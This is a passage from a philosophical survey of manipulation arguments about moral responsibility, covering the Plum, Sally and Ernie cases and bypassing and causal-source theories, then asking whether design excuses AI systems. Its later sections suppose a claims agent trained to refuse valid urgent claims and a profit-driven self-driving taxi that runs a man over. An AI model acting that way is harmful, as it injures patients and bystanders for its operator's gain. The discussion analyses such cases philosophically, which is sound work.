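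Several critics objected that controlled Plum is hardly an agent, since his own thoughts seem to have no effect on what he does if scientists produce all his states. Pereboom has revised the story to answer this objection. In a recent version, which De Marco and Cyr quote, the scientists press a button just before Plum begins to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he would not have killed White if they had not pressed it. The revised Plum is closer to Sally than the original, because he thinks for himself and the scientists have changed only his priorities.

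Compatibilists can answer in two ways. In a hard-line reply, they reject the first premise and accept that the manipulated agent is, or at least may be, responsible. In a soft-line reply, they accept that he is not responsible but reject the second premise, so they have to name something that sets him apart from ordinary people.

### The hard-line reply

Harry Frankfurt took the hard line without reservation. On his theory, people act freely if they are moved by a desire they want to be moved by, and Sally passes this test as easily as Chuck does. He wrote that how freely someone acts does not depend "on the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose". De Marco and Cyr attribute a similar view to Gary Watson.

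Frankfurt's position is less strange than it first sounds, because nobody chooses their inborn temperament or who raises them, and parents deliberately try to shape their children's values. Chuck presumably never chose to enjoy torturing animals. If Sally has an excuse because her cruelty came from outside her, Chuck seems to have one for the cruelty he started with. Structuralists avoid this problem by looking only at what the two are like now, and neither sees anything wrong with killing for pleasure.

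They also have an explanation of why Sally seems less guilty. McKenna suggested in 2004 that a manipulated person is just as responsible as anyone else for what she does afterwards, but is responsible for fewer things. Chuck is to blame for the killing and for making himself into a killer, whereas Sally is to blame only for the killing. This accounts for some of the difference, but not for why some people acquit Sally, since they think she should not be blamed even for killing her neighbour.

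Another suggestion is that anger at the psychologists distracts people from Sally's guilt. De Marco and Cyr test this with the case of Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm passed over her house and changed her in the same way. The next morning she planned and carried out the murder of her neighbour. If Natalie seems blameless too, anger at a manipulator cannot be the reason, because no one manipulated her. Paul Russell has proposed that the victim of manipulation is responsible but that the manipulator has no standing to blame her. That would explain why the psychologists could not decently blame Sally, but not why uninvolved people also hesitate to blame her.

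McKenna has a more general reason for preferring the hard line. If a compatibilist points out that the manipulated Plum lacks some capacity that responsible people have, the incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that Plum has it. Unless the causes of an ordinary free action are for some reason impossible to reproduce artificially, the incompatibilist can keep revising the story until Plum is manipulated but meets every condition the compatibilist sets for responsibility.

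McKenna therefore runs Pereboom's stories in the opposite direction. He starts with ordinary Plum, a man who can feel remorse, pride, gratitude and resentment like anyone else. The dispute is over whether such a man is responsible in a deterministic world, so an open-minded person should start out undecided about him. If there is no relevant difference between one story and the next, she should also be undecided about controlled Plum. McKenna claims only that it is unclear whether controlled Plum is responsible, which is enough to put Pereboom's first premise in doubt.

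Pereboom replies that undecided people are open to new considerations, and that the case of controlled Plum is one. He argues that people have a clearer judgment about controlled Plum than about ordinary Plum, so they should use that judgment to decide about ordinary Plum. Only someone convinced that nothing could settle the question would stay undecided. McKenna concedes that the case counts for something, but he sets other examples against it. Nomy Arpaly has pointed out that religious conversion, the birth of a child or a change in hormones can transform people in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and that few of us excuse them for what they do afterwards. McKenna adds the example of a woman who, as a child, watched a parent die slowly when chemotherapy was new and brutal. She grew up determined not to waste her life, and sees this history as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits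 that such examples count against him.

These cases do less to show that Sally is guilty. McKenna says that they resemble trained Plum, and the woman in his example had many years to live with her values and question them. Sudden conversions are closer to Sally's case. Mele argues that converts who remain responsible were able to accept or reject the change as it happened, while McKenna thinks that many of them were not. But if a conversion did overwhelm a gentle man in his sleep, and he killed someone for his new faith the next morning, people might not blame him as they would blame a lifelong fanatic.

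### What makes values a person's own?

We can excuse Sally without looking at her past. Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin hold that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which Sally plausibly lost overnight. Mele tests this by reversing the case, so that the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old kindness and he wakes up and does charitable deeds. He can do the right thing for the right reasons, so on this theory he deserves praise, and some of its defenders accept that he does. Many people think he deserves no more credit for these deeds than Sally deserves blame for the murder. If they are right, something in the history of Chuck's and Sally's values must matter.

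Historicists commonly say that the problem is bypassing. On De Marco's (2021) account in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, people have capacities for control over their mental lives, such as the capacity to assess their values critically, endorse them and sustain them. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* adds the capacity to strengthen or weaken one's desires to fit one's judgments about what is good. A change bypasses these capacities if it does not work through them. An argument from the professor would have engaged the student Beth's ability to judge whether her hobbies were worth the time, but the brain surgery did not.

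The simplest historicist rule would be that people are never responsible for acting on an attitude that they acquired by bypassing and did not ask for. This rule would excuse far too much, because indigestion, low blood sugar and chance remarks also affect what people want without passing through their judgment. Mele gives the example of Carl, who has promised himself to go six months without snacks. He has several resistible urges a day and sometimes gives in. A manipulator then starts flashing subliminal messages that cause about one more urge a day, and Carl gives in to about 5 per cent of the extra urges. It would be odd to say that he is responsible for the snacks he eats because of natural urges but not for the others. Bypassing theorists therefore agree that bypassing alone does not excuse someone, but they disagree about what else is needed.

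Mele's condition is the most detailed. He holds that a person is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do something of that kind.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent bypassing, to which the person did not consent and for which he or she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed those values and made the act attractive.
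4. As a result, either the person could not do otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that are equally new and radically unlike the ones that were lost.

Mele uses "could not do otherwise" in a special sense, which he takes from Daniel Dennett's discussion of Martin Luther's "Here I stand". Luther's judgment was working properly, but he saw his situation so clearly that he could not have acted differently. Sally meets all four parts of the condition. Chuck does not, since he brought about his own transformation. Mele offers the condition as only one way to be excused, so he does not claim that everyone who fails to meet it is responsible. He has also suggested that a person who was not responsible for her old values is still excused if she meets the other three parts.

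Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain ownership differently in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people are responsible for an act only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. People make such a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which normally happens as they grow up. A child learns that her choices have effects, comes to accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and has good evidence for both beliefs. If someone later replaces her decision-making process with a different kind, she has not taken responsibility for the new one. However, Sally might take responsibility for her new way of thinking almost immediately. Fischer has since written that people need "a reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter new attitudes through their own character and practical reasoning.

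McKenna takes a hard line against Pereboom, but he later worked out a historical condition of his own. It applies to values that a person can neither get rid of nor weaken before she has to act, and that she has had no chance to assess with abilities she already had. All these accounts focus on the values that a manipulator adds. But a manipulator might only erase a man's compassion, leaving the man with a greed that he had always had and kept in check. *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* argues that bypassing theorists should widen their conditions to cover more than the attitudes a person acquires through bypassing.

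None of this applies to someone who never had earlier values. Programmed Plum had none to lose, and neither did the person in another of Mele's cases, whom a goddess creates as a zygote so that he will do a certain thing thirty years later. Historicists who rely on bypassing need a separate answer for designed agents.

### Local and global manipulation

How much the manipulator changes also affects whether the victim can recover. In De Marco's example of local manipulation, manipulators implant in Judith only a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane, and she punches Jane when they meet the next day. In a second example, scientists give Paul, a selfish father, the values of Pat, who worked for years to become a devoted one. Paul wakes up surprised to care about his daughter, reflects on the change, and takes out a large loan to pay for her first year at college. This manipulation is global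 because it replaced both the desire he acted on and the standards he would use to judge the change.

Judith can find out that something is wrong. Her other values are intact, so she will probably reject the desire if she thinks about it. De Marco suggests that she can become responsible for acting on it in two ways. She may consider the desire and decide that she does not much want to change it, or she may decide that she wants to be rid of it and then have the chance to remove it or learn to resist it. Until then, she also has the more familiar excuse that the desire is very hard to resist.

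Paul's position is worse, although he feels no conflict. He has already reflected on his new values and approved of them. If reflection were enough to make them his own, he would have been responsible for taking out the loan that same day, and historicists say that he was not. They need to explain what more he has to do, and De Marco reports that none of them has fully done so. Mele describes one way the new values might become Paul's own. Paul has always valued his own happiness above everything else, and the scientists left this value alone. After a year he has learned that nothing makes him as happy as his children do, and he embraces his new values because they serve this old one. This is plausible, but it works only because the scientists left Paul a value of his own for the new ones to serve.

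### Values that come from a machine

The philosopher Xiaofei Liu argues that bypassing is the wrong explanation. In Liu's version of the case, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed the machine or controls it. The signals give Plum his character and values and prompt him to think in particular ways, but he seems like anyone else and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. He kills White. Liu argues that if bypassing theorists say the signals bypass Plum's control over his mind, they must say the same about ordinary causes in a deterministic world, and then nobody is responsible. If they say the signals do not bypass his control, they must accept that Plum is responsible, and that he would still be responsible if a human manipulator sent the same signals. This is the kind of hard-line reply that bypassing theorists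 wanted to avoid.

De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that Liu treats two different cases as one. For simplicity, he assumes that the signals first affect Plum shortly before the killing. In the strong version, Plum's values had ruled out even wanting to kill White, and the signals suddenly transform them so that he cannot do otherwise. He meets Mele's condition and has an excuse. This does not imply that everyone in a deterministic world is excused, because people there can still examine and revise their values, and because acting on an attitude acquired by bypassing is not enough for an excuse. In the weak version, the signals affect Plum about as much as a friend's provoking remark would. He is responsible for the killing, and would be equally responsible if a person had sent the signals. De Marco thinks this is not much of a hard line, since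 few people would find it counterintuitive.

This seems to be a good answer to Liu. It also makes clear that, for bypassing theorists, the excuse depends on how radical the change was and what the person could still do about it, as well as on bypassing itself. There are many versions between the strong and the weak one, which vary in how many of Plum's values the signals change, how central those values are to him, and how able he still is to resist.

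Gradual manipulation is harder to judge. Suppose someone sends Plum weak signals throughout his life, none of which changes him much, until he decides to kill White. No single signal meets Mele's condition, so a historicist who applies the condition to each signal separately will find Plum responsible. De Marco is not sure what people will think of this case. He compares it to advertising and product design, which already push people repeatedly towards particular choices, and stresses that Plum was in control of every decision along the way. Unlike Sally, Plum still had most of his old values at each step and might have used them to resist. But that matters only if he had some chance to notice what was happening, and he may never have had one if the signals bypassed his judgment.

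### Without a manipulator, or without determinism

Other philosophers who take the soft line argue that the victim's relation to the manipulator excuses the victim. The most developed theory of this kind comes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017), who argue that people are fully responsible only for acts of which they are the causal source. The causal source is the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable causal relation to the act. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) illustrates strength and stability with shootings. An expert marksman's decision about where to aim is a much better guide to where the bullet goes than a novice's, so the expert's decision has a stronger relation to the result. If no doctor is near, a bullet in the leg and a bullet in the heart may both kill, but the shot to the heart would have killed under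 many more conditions, so its relation to the death is more stable.

A skilled manipulator who wants Sally's neighbour dead plans for obstacles. On Deery and Nahmias's theory, the manipulator's decision can therefore be more closely tied to the murder than Sally's own decision is, in which case the source of the murder lies outside her. Natalie's case is the obvious difficulty for this theory, because natural forces changed her, not a manipulator. Deery and Nahmias accept that people changed this way are responsible, so anyone who thinks Natalie is as innocent as Sally will want a different theory.

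Cases with a manipulator are also a problem for the theory. Hannah Tierney and David Glick imagine a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin's decision has the stronger relation to the murder, because he chooses the time, the place and the poison. The boss's decision has the more stable relation, because he could hire someone else if the assassin failed. Neither decision has both, so the theory seems to imply that neither man is the source. De Marco and Cyr also imagine an unskilled surgeon who turns a gentle woman into a murderer by luck, and a version of Sally's story in which she kills a second person the psychologists did not know about. In both cases the manipulator's intention is only loosely connected with the killing, but the killer seems no more to blame than Sally was in the original story.

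Manipulation cases without determinism also raise a problem for Pereboom. Mele describes a woman whom manipulators change just as they changed Sally, but who lives in a world where determinism is false. Until the last moment, it remains open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin brother or pass out. She kills the first. If she is blameless, determinism cannot be the reason, which suggests that determinism may not be what excuses controlled Plum either. Stephen Kearns puts the general point as a dilemma. If manipulation removes responsibility, then manipulated people differ from ordinary ones after all. If it does not, then incompatibilists should be able to argue their case without it, and Kearns doubts that their examples would then convince anyone.

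An incompatibilist can reply that people may be excused for more than one reason, so manipulation may excuse a woman even if determinism does not. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of Pereboom's argument, which needs determinism to be the best explanation of why controlled Plum is blameless. If manipulation is an excuse in its own right, it adequately explains why controlled Plum is blameless, and it no longer follows that ordinary Plum is blameless too.

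### Less blame instead of none

So far the choice has been between blaming the manipulated person and excusing her completely. In "A new approach to manipulation arguments" (2011), Patrick Todd argued that incompatibilists make things needlessly hard for themselves by insisting that she is entirely blameless. It would be enough for them if manipulation reduced the blame. Applied to programmed Plum, his argument runs:

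1. If programmed Plum deserves less blame because of how he came to act, then determinism reduces blame for everyone.
2. If determinism reduces blame, compatibilism is false.
3. Programmed Plum does deserve less blame.
4. So compatibilism is false.

The third premise will persuade some people who would not agree that Plum is wholly innocent. A hard-liner like Frankfurt can still reject it, and a soft-liner can reject the first premise by pointing to a difference between Plum and everyone else. But the second premise is the weakest. Tierney, in *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument* (2013), and Justin Capes, in the same year, replied that compatibilists can accept that determinism reduces blame. They need only hold that a person can be responsible in a deterministic world, and a person who deserves a little less blame is still responsible. Tierney adds that Todd has helped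 compatibilists answer Pereboom's original argument. Once responsibility comes in degrees, they can agree that something is wrong with blaming Plum fully but deny that he is innocent.

Andrew Khoury's "Manipulation and mitigation" (2014) responds to Tierney and offers a parallel argument for compatibilism, which he considers just as powerful as Todd's argument for incompatibilism. An argument of this kind could work as follows. If programmed Plum deserves even slight blame, then an agent whose acts are determined can be blameworthy, which is the compatibilist thesis. Todd lowered the standard that incompatibilists have to meet, but anyone who uses his lower standard and concludes that Plum deserves *some* blame has accepted compatibilism.

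A partial excuse fits many manipulated people better than full guilt or complete innocence. Martin Montminy and Daniel Tinney (2018) think controlled Plum deserves blame, but less than usual, because doing the right thing is harder for him. In most similar situations where he had an opportunity to kill for personal gain, he would have done so. Cyr argues that compatibilists have to say something similar about certain people whose values someone else changed in mid-life. De Marco reaches a similar result from the historicist side. He suggests that a person whose values were changed by bypassing deserves less blame for some of her acts the more severe the change was, or the more it reduced her opportunity to assess her new values and her ability to act differently.

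How long ago the change took place also matters. Suppose Sally escapes arrest and kills again ten years later. By then she has lived with her new values, heard what other people think of murder and had many chances to change. De Marco allows that people can become responsible again once they have had a proper opportunity to shed their new values, learn to resist them or fit them in with their other values, so Sally's excuse would probably be weaker for the second murder than for the first. It is hard to say how much weaker, because the psychologists replaced the values that might have led her to use those chances, and historicists have not yet explained how someone in that position makes her values her own.

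## Does being designed excuse an AI system for everything it does?

Historicists can say that Sally has an excuse because the psychologists took away her kind values. Many AI systems have no such past. Suppose the developer had trained the claims agent from the start to put the insurer's costs ahead of patients' injuries. The agent would have had no better priorities to lose, but people would still have chosen its priorities for it. If this is an excuse, it is an unusually broad one. The developer shaped all the agent's priorities, so the excuse would cover everything the agent did and would work more like an exemption.

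We again assume that the agent has the capacities needed for culpability, meaning that it understands moral reasons, can reflect on its priorities and can act on its conclusions.

### Engineering as manipulation

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that even a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values might not be responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities and the character that goes with them. They grant robots these capacities to avoid a weakness in the usual arguments against robot responsibility. A philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation.

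Their model is Beth, the philosopher whose dean arranged for scientists to replace her values. A robot has no earlier values to replace, though, so they borrow a further idea from Mele, who imagines a devil creating an agent with certain values already in place. The devil does not bypass the agent's control over its own mind, since it had none at the time, but Mele still calls these values compelled. In his sense, a value is compelled if the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange this itself. An agent cannot shed a value if its own psychology prevents it from voluntarily creating conditions in which it could get rid of the value or greatly weaken it. The argument is then roughly:

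1. Compelled values undermine an agent's responsibility for the acts that stem from them.
2. A robot needs some basic goal from its engineers, because without one it would do nothing at all.
3. The robot cannot shed this goal, so the goal is compelled.
4. So the robot's responsibility for whatever it does in pursuit of the goal is undermined.

Hakli and Mäkelä do not think that the ability to learn makes a designed system responsible for what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a score for each and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. It may end up doing things that surprise its makers, but they chose the scoring rule that guides everything it learns.

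The scoring rule shapes the dispositions in a language model's parameters during training, but the finished model does not use the rule. The argument can still be adapted, since a finished model usually cannot change its own parameters either. But an agent that cannot get rid of a priority may still be able to act against it. Someone who will never lose her fear of heights can climb a ladder to rescue a child. Similarly, a claims agent that could not stop giving weight to costs might still pay when the patient's need was great enough.

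The standard objection to the argument is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, so humans should have the same excuse. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the excuse depends on the kind of influence. They describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same, and ask whether we can even imagine one that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics.

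This reply seems to take back what Hakli and Mäkelä granted at the start, that the robot could reflect on its values and adopt the ones it found best supported by reasons, as the mercenary did. Perhaps they mean that the robot still could not change its most basic goal. But people also seem to have some concerns that they did not choose and cannot shed, such as wanting to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot answer that these concerns came from evolution rather than from another agent, because they also say that compulsion does not have to come from an agent. So if compelled basic values always excuse robots, they excuse people too.

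Hakli and Mäkelä restated the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), partly to answer philosophers who think a machine might bear some responsibility as a member of a group that includes people. They hold that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. This follows if design removes moral agency altogether. If design only makes some values harder to resist, a partial excuse seems more natural.

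### Why companies might escape their design

Companies are also artificial. Their founders give them a purpose and write the rules by which they make decisions, yet people blame companies all the time. Hakli and Mäkelä think this practice is doubtful too, because a group can act only through its members and stays under their control. They concede that this part of their argument does not apply to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous control.

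On another version of the design argument, a company is responsible because of its members. This version relies on the distinction between restricting someone's options and controlling how he chooses. Suppose a man wants Zoe to suffer, and secretly blocks every option open to her enemy Adam that would not hurt her. Adam freely picks one of the cruel options that remain, and he is to blame for it. But if the man had altered Adam's mind so that he could conceive only of hurting Zoe, Adam would not be to blame. Design supposedly resembles the second case, because it determines what an artificial agent wants and how it weighs its options, and the agent has no standpoint outside the design from which to object.

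A company has a standpoint that does not come from its design. If its directors come to care about a river that the company pollutes, they can rewrite its policies, even though their concern did not come from its founding documents. Because the company's decisions are made up of theirs, its design never controls it completely, and on this view only complete control would excuse it. A machine has no people inside it. Its developers and users can revise it, but they are outside it, so their freedom is not the machine's. Randomness would not free the machine from its design, because the design settles how it responds to a random result. The ability to rewrite its own code would not free it either, because it would choose the changes by the standards it started with.

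The point about rewriting proves too much, because it would apply to people as well. A woman who examines the values her parents taught her uses judgment that they helped to form, yet most people don't conclude that she can never escape her upbringing. If she can revise her values bit by bit, using some to criticize others, we need a reason why a machine with the same ability could not. The company's directors also got their values from somewhere. The contrast with companies shows that an artificial agent can have values its founders did not choose, but human members may not be the only possible source of such values.

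Defenders of this version allow one exception. If engineers give a robot only the general aim of making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from happy people, its design might be too weak to control it in the relevant sense. Michael Garnett has argued similarly that people can be free despite others' influence, as long as it stays below some threshold. Nobody has said where the threshold lies for machines.

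This exception could matter a great deal for language models. A program that sorts faces into fixed categories follows its makers' plan closely. A language model learns much of what it can do from text that nobody wrote for that purpose, and its developers may then train it on general principles. But they also test it for particular kinds of behaviour and keep training it until it shows them. The same model could therefore have a weakly designed sense of humour and a strongly designed reluctance to pay claims. Design would then excuse only some of its acts.

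### Diana and Ernie

Philosophers were arguing about design well before anyone applied the argument to robots. In the best-known case, which Mele introduced in 2006, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and complete state of her deterministic world, and uses them to work out exactly which zygote to create in a woman named Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, whose action brings about the event on schedule. He deliberates normally, and Diana never interferes with him after creating the zygote.

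*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie, whose zygote Diana designed, with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible, or at least less responsible than Bernie. Theories about bypassing cannot explain this judgment, because Diana bypassed nothing. Incompatibilists explain it by arguing that Ernie is not responsible and does not differ from Bernie in any relevant way, so determinism excuses both.

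Fischer takes the hard line on design, accepting that a designed agent can be responsible, but not on direct manipulation. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he holds that programmed Plum is responsible, since the scientists' causal role is confined to the beginning of Plum's life, but that controlled Plum is not. The cases differ in whether the agent owns the process that produces his decisions. Scientists who produce a man's reasoning directly, moment by moment, replace whatever process he would otherwise have used. Ernie has only ever had one way of making decisions, and he took responsibility for it as he grew up. Diana overrode nothing of his, because she acted before he existed.

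This gives only limited support for holding a designed machine responsible, because Ernie had a childhood in which to take ownership of how he makes decisions, and a machine may not have had a similar chance. If a developer trained a model to say that it accepts blame for its decisions, the statement would show only that the training worked. On Fischer's account, being designed would not excuse the claims agent, but it might be excused if it never had the chance to take ownership of how it makes decisions.

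Kearns published his dilemma about manipulation as a reply to the Ernie case. The dilemma counts against using the case to show that determinism excuses everyone, but it does not show that Ernie is to blame. Even if determinism excuses no one, a developer's plan might still excuse a machine.

According to De Marco and Cyr, Markus Schlosser suggests that the relevant difference could be that an agent like Ernie has been "rigged to interact with the circumstances" so that he ends up acting as he does. Diana chose Ernie's zygote to fit his situation, but nobody did this for Bernie. The claims agent's case falls between the two, because its developer knew it would face expensive claims and gave it priorities for dealing with them, but knew nothing about this patient.

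### Whether the developer intended the harm

Robyn Waller's view focuses on the designer's intention. She holds that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act than she otherwise would if three things are true:

1. Another agent intends that she perform the act, and the intention is effective.
2. That agent brings the act about by intervening.
3. She did not deliberately get the other agent to have this intention.

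The third condition keeps people from arranging their own excuses. Someone who pays a hypnotist to make him violent cannot then excuse himself by saying that the hypnotist intended the violence.

Ernie meets all three conditions, so he is less to blame than Bernie. It's less clear that the claims agent meets them. Its developer intended it to save money, and may have intended it to refuse some valid claims, but probably did not intend this patient to go without treatment. If Waller's conditions apply only to the particular act, the agent may have no excuse. One could describe the intended act more broadly, as refusing expensive claims, but then the excuse depends on the description chosen.

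De Marco and Cyr raise a different problem. A friend who gently persuades someone to do something, or sincerely invites her to a party, intends the result and helps bring it about, so Waller's conditions seem to imply that the person persuaded or invited is less responsible for what she does. Requiring the other agent to act with great skill would avoid this, but would also deny an excuse to someone whose manipulator succeeded by luck.

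Gideon Yaffe's 2003 account fits software development better. He points out that manipulators typically monitor how their victim is learning to respond to reasons, and intervene if the process goes off course. An ordinary person whose development goes off course just turns out differently, so more possible lives are open to her than to the victim. The account doesn't require the manipulator to intend that the victim do anything in particular. Developers who repeatedly test a model and retrain it until it ranks costs above injuries are doing roughly what Yaffe describes, even if they have never heard of the patient. His account applies less well to a developer who trains a model once and accepts the result.

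Other philosophers explain differently what is wrong with being the product of somebody's plan. Marcela Herdova thinks that Ernie is Diana's tool. Among the signs she lists are that Diana secretly ensured his behaviour and had an interest in it, and she holds that a person can be a tool to a greater or lesser degree. Eric Barnes thinks that manipulators deprive their victims of the creativity that responsibility requires, which is the ability to act in some way that their community has not communicated to them. The claims agent is a tool in the everyday sense, but so is an employee whom a firm trains and pays to keep costs down, and she still has some responsibility for refusing a claim that she knows is valid.

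Gudmunsen proposes a more general principle that only the actions of other agents can undermine an agent's autonomy. This would give Hakli and Mäkelä the answer they lack to the objection about genes, because evolution is not an agent and does not impose its purposes on anyone. It would also explain why Ernie seems less free than Bernie. But it also implies that Natalie, whose kindness a storm destroyed overnight, would be as autonomous as she was before, which is hard to accept. Parents are agents too, and they try hard to shape their children's values, so the principle still needs an account of when other agents' influence does undermine autonomy, since it covers only what can.

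### Which cause is the source?

In their theory of the causal source, Deery and Nahmias try to state precisely how a designer can have more control over an act than the agent who performs it. In their example, which Tierney and Glick discuss in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, two men named Danny and Manny have lives that are exactly alike. Each finds a wallet containing $500 on a deserted street, thinks about returning it and decides to keep the money. Danny's parents conceived him in the ordinary way, but Diana created Manny thirty years before he finds the wallet so that he would take the money.

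Tierney and Glick call the theory's two conditions reliability and stability. Reliability is how widely a cause predicts the result when only that cause varies. Stability is how widely it predicts the result when the background circumstances vary.

Manny's decision and Diana's are equally reliable, so they can differ only in stability. If a police officer had suddenly appeared, Manny's decision might not have led to the theft. But Diana would have known about the officer thirty years in advance and planned around him. Her decision is therefore the source of the theft, and Manny is not fully responsible. Nobody planned Danny's life, so his own decision is the source of his theft.

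A cause from thirty years earlier can outrank the decision made on the spot, and an invented example shows when. Suppose the developer can train the claims agent to put either costs or patients first. With costs first, the agent decides to refuse 90 of every 100 valid urgent claims. With patients first, it decides to refuse only 10. Its decisions do not always take effect. When it decides to refuse, a clerk pays anyway in 5 cases out of 100, and when it decides to approve, 5 payments out of 100 fail.

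| What changes | Patients without treatment, per 100 claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to refuse instead of to approve | 95 instead of 5 | 90 |
| The developer puts costs first instead of patients | 86 instead of 14 | 72 |

The figure of 86 is the sum of 85.5 refusals that take effect (95 per cent of 90) and 0.5 approvals that fail (5 per cent of 10). The developer's choice makes less difference than the agent's decision because it affects the outcome only through that decision. It changes the decision in 80 cases out of 100, and the decision changes the outcome in 90 out of 100, so the choice has an effect of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on the outcome. Multiplying by a number no greater than one cannot produce an increase, so on this simple measure a distant cause cannot make more difference than a nearer one if all its influence passes through the nearer one.

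Now suppose that a developer who puts costs first also adds a second program to check the agent's approvals, so that 90 of every 100 approved claims end in refusal anyway. The agent's decision now hardly matters, since 95 patients out of 100 go without treatment if it refuses and 90 do if it approves. The developer's choice makes a difference of about 80 patients in 100, because 94 or 95 go without treatment instead of 14. The distant cause now makes more difference than the nearer one because it has a second route to the same result. These averages are only a rough substitute for Deery and Nahmias's two conditions, but they show what Diana's advantage is. She does not need a second program, because her foresight lets her adjust the plan in advance to whatever would have gone wrong.

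Marius Usher denies that Diana has this advantage. If it rained on the day of the theft, he says, she could do nothing about it, because her work had ended thirty years earlier. Tierney and Glick answer that in a world where it was going to rain, she would have foreseen the rain and made a slightly different zygote. This seems right about Diana, but it depends entirely on her knowledge. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, have since argued that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours, so there may be no one like Diana even if everything has a determining cause.

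No developer has foresight like Diana's. A developer that trains the claims agent, releases it and never looks at it again would probably not be the causal source of the agent's refusals, but one that watches its decisions and corrects every departure from the plan might be. On this account, a system is not excused merely because it was designed, though it can be if its designer continues to control it.

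Tierney and Glick also doubt that the causal source is always the right one to blame. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. Both the distraction and the pothole were necessary for the crash, but the pothole might be the more stable cause, meaning that it would lead to a crash under a wider range of conditions. If the most stable cause is the source, then blaming the source would mean blaming the pothole instead of the driver. Counting only people as causes does not solve the problem. Suppose an alert truck driver is passing, and the weight of her truck makes the crash far worse. Her driving could have the more stable relation to the crash, even though she did nothing wrong and the distracted driver did.

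If Deery and Nahmias said that either condition is enough to make someone a source, Manny would be a source of the theft too, because his decision is as reliable as Diana's. If they said that being a source is a matter of degree, Manny and Danny would be equally responsible, because Manny's relation to the theft is exactly as strong as Danny's and a stronger cause elsewhere does not weaken it. Both changes give up the contrast that the theory was supposed to explain. The pothole example also shows a limit of the invented figures above. A difference of 80 in 100 means that the developer had a great deal of control over the refusals, but whether the developer or the agent deserves blame also depends on what each knew and should have done.

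### What a designer would have to leave open

Gudmunsen's thesis concludes that designed systems generally cannot be responsible because they are not autonomous, although some kinds of design may be exceptions. It recommends letting artificial agents evolve in simulations where something like natural selection shapes their behaviour. By 2025 Gudmunsen had become more optimistic, and argued against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. Designed agents can also be responsible under each of the main replies to cases like Ernie's, but the constraints on the designer differ, and some are much stricter than others.

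Structuralists would require only that the designer give the system the right capacities, though even that may be difficult. If Fischer is right, the system would also need time and experience to take ownership of how it makes decisions. On Deery and Nahmias's theory, the designer would have to give up the power to correct the system whenever it chose something the designer didn't want. Gudmunsen's own principle seems the strictest, since the designer could not impose any values at all.

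The last requirement may not favour evolution as clearly as the thesis suggests. People who run a simulation decide what counts as success in it, and could keep adjusting this until they got the agents they wanted. Training a language model is also automatic, and nobody chooses its details. People can steer either process towards particular values, and what matters is how closely they do so.

A developer may have good reasons not to meet any of these constraints. A system that can reject its developer's priorities is harder to keep safe, even if blaming it is easier to justify. The insurer's patients would be better off with an agent that always paid valid claims, even if it could never be blamed for anything, than with one that refused those claims and was fully responsible for doing so.

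### Whose values are they?

Some philosophers ask whether designing an AI system wrongs it. Bartek Chomanski argued in 2019 that people who create artificial servants with human-level intelligence inevitably show a vice of manipulativeness, because they choose another mind's desires to suit themselves. Maciej Musiał later asked whether anyone could design an artificial person of any kind without being manipulative. But Chomanski conceded that, on some views of autonomy, such servants could be fully autonomous. If so, a system could be to blame for what it did even if its makers were manipulative in creating it. Similarly, a man whose parents had him only so that he would run the family firm may have a complaint against them, but that complaint does not excuse him if he cheats a customer.

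Design may also excuse a system in one sense of responsibility but not in another. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximize profit. At night, in a narrow lane, it detects a man lying in the road. It cannot drive around him, stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so it runs him over. They compare it with Travis, a human taxi driver who does the same thing for the same reason. Travis's act shows indifference to moral considerations, and they argue that Tesber's does too, because Tesber's lack of any desire for what is right or good explains it.

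Altehenger and colleagues claim only that Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense. It may be fitting to call the taxi ruthless and disapprove of what it did without thinking it deserves anger or punishment. On this account, blameworthiness of this kind depends only on how an act relates to what the agent wants or fails to want, so it doesn't matter that engineers decided what Tesber would want. If they are right, the claims agent is callous even if its developer made it callous. Being designed could still be a reason not to hold it accountable.

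In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes that Claude's choices can be Claude's own even though its values come from training. By this it means that the choices coherently and rationally express what Claude is, and that Claude endorses them. Anthropic points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It also admits that Claude's agreement with the constitution is partly a result of training on it, and does not treat this agreement as strong evidence that the constitution is right.

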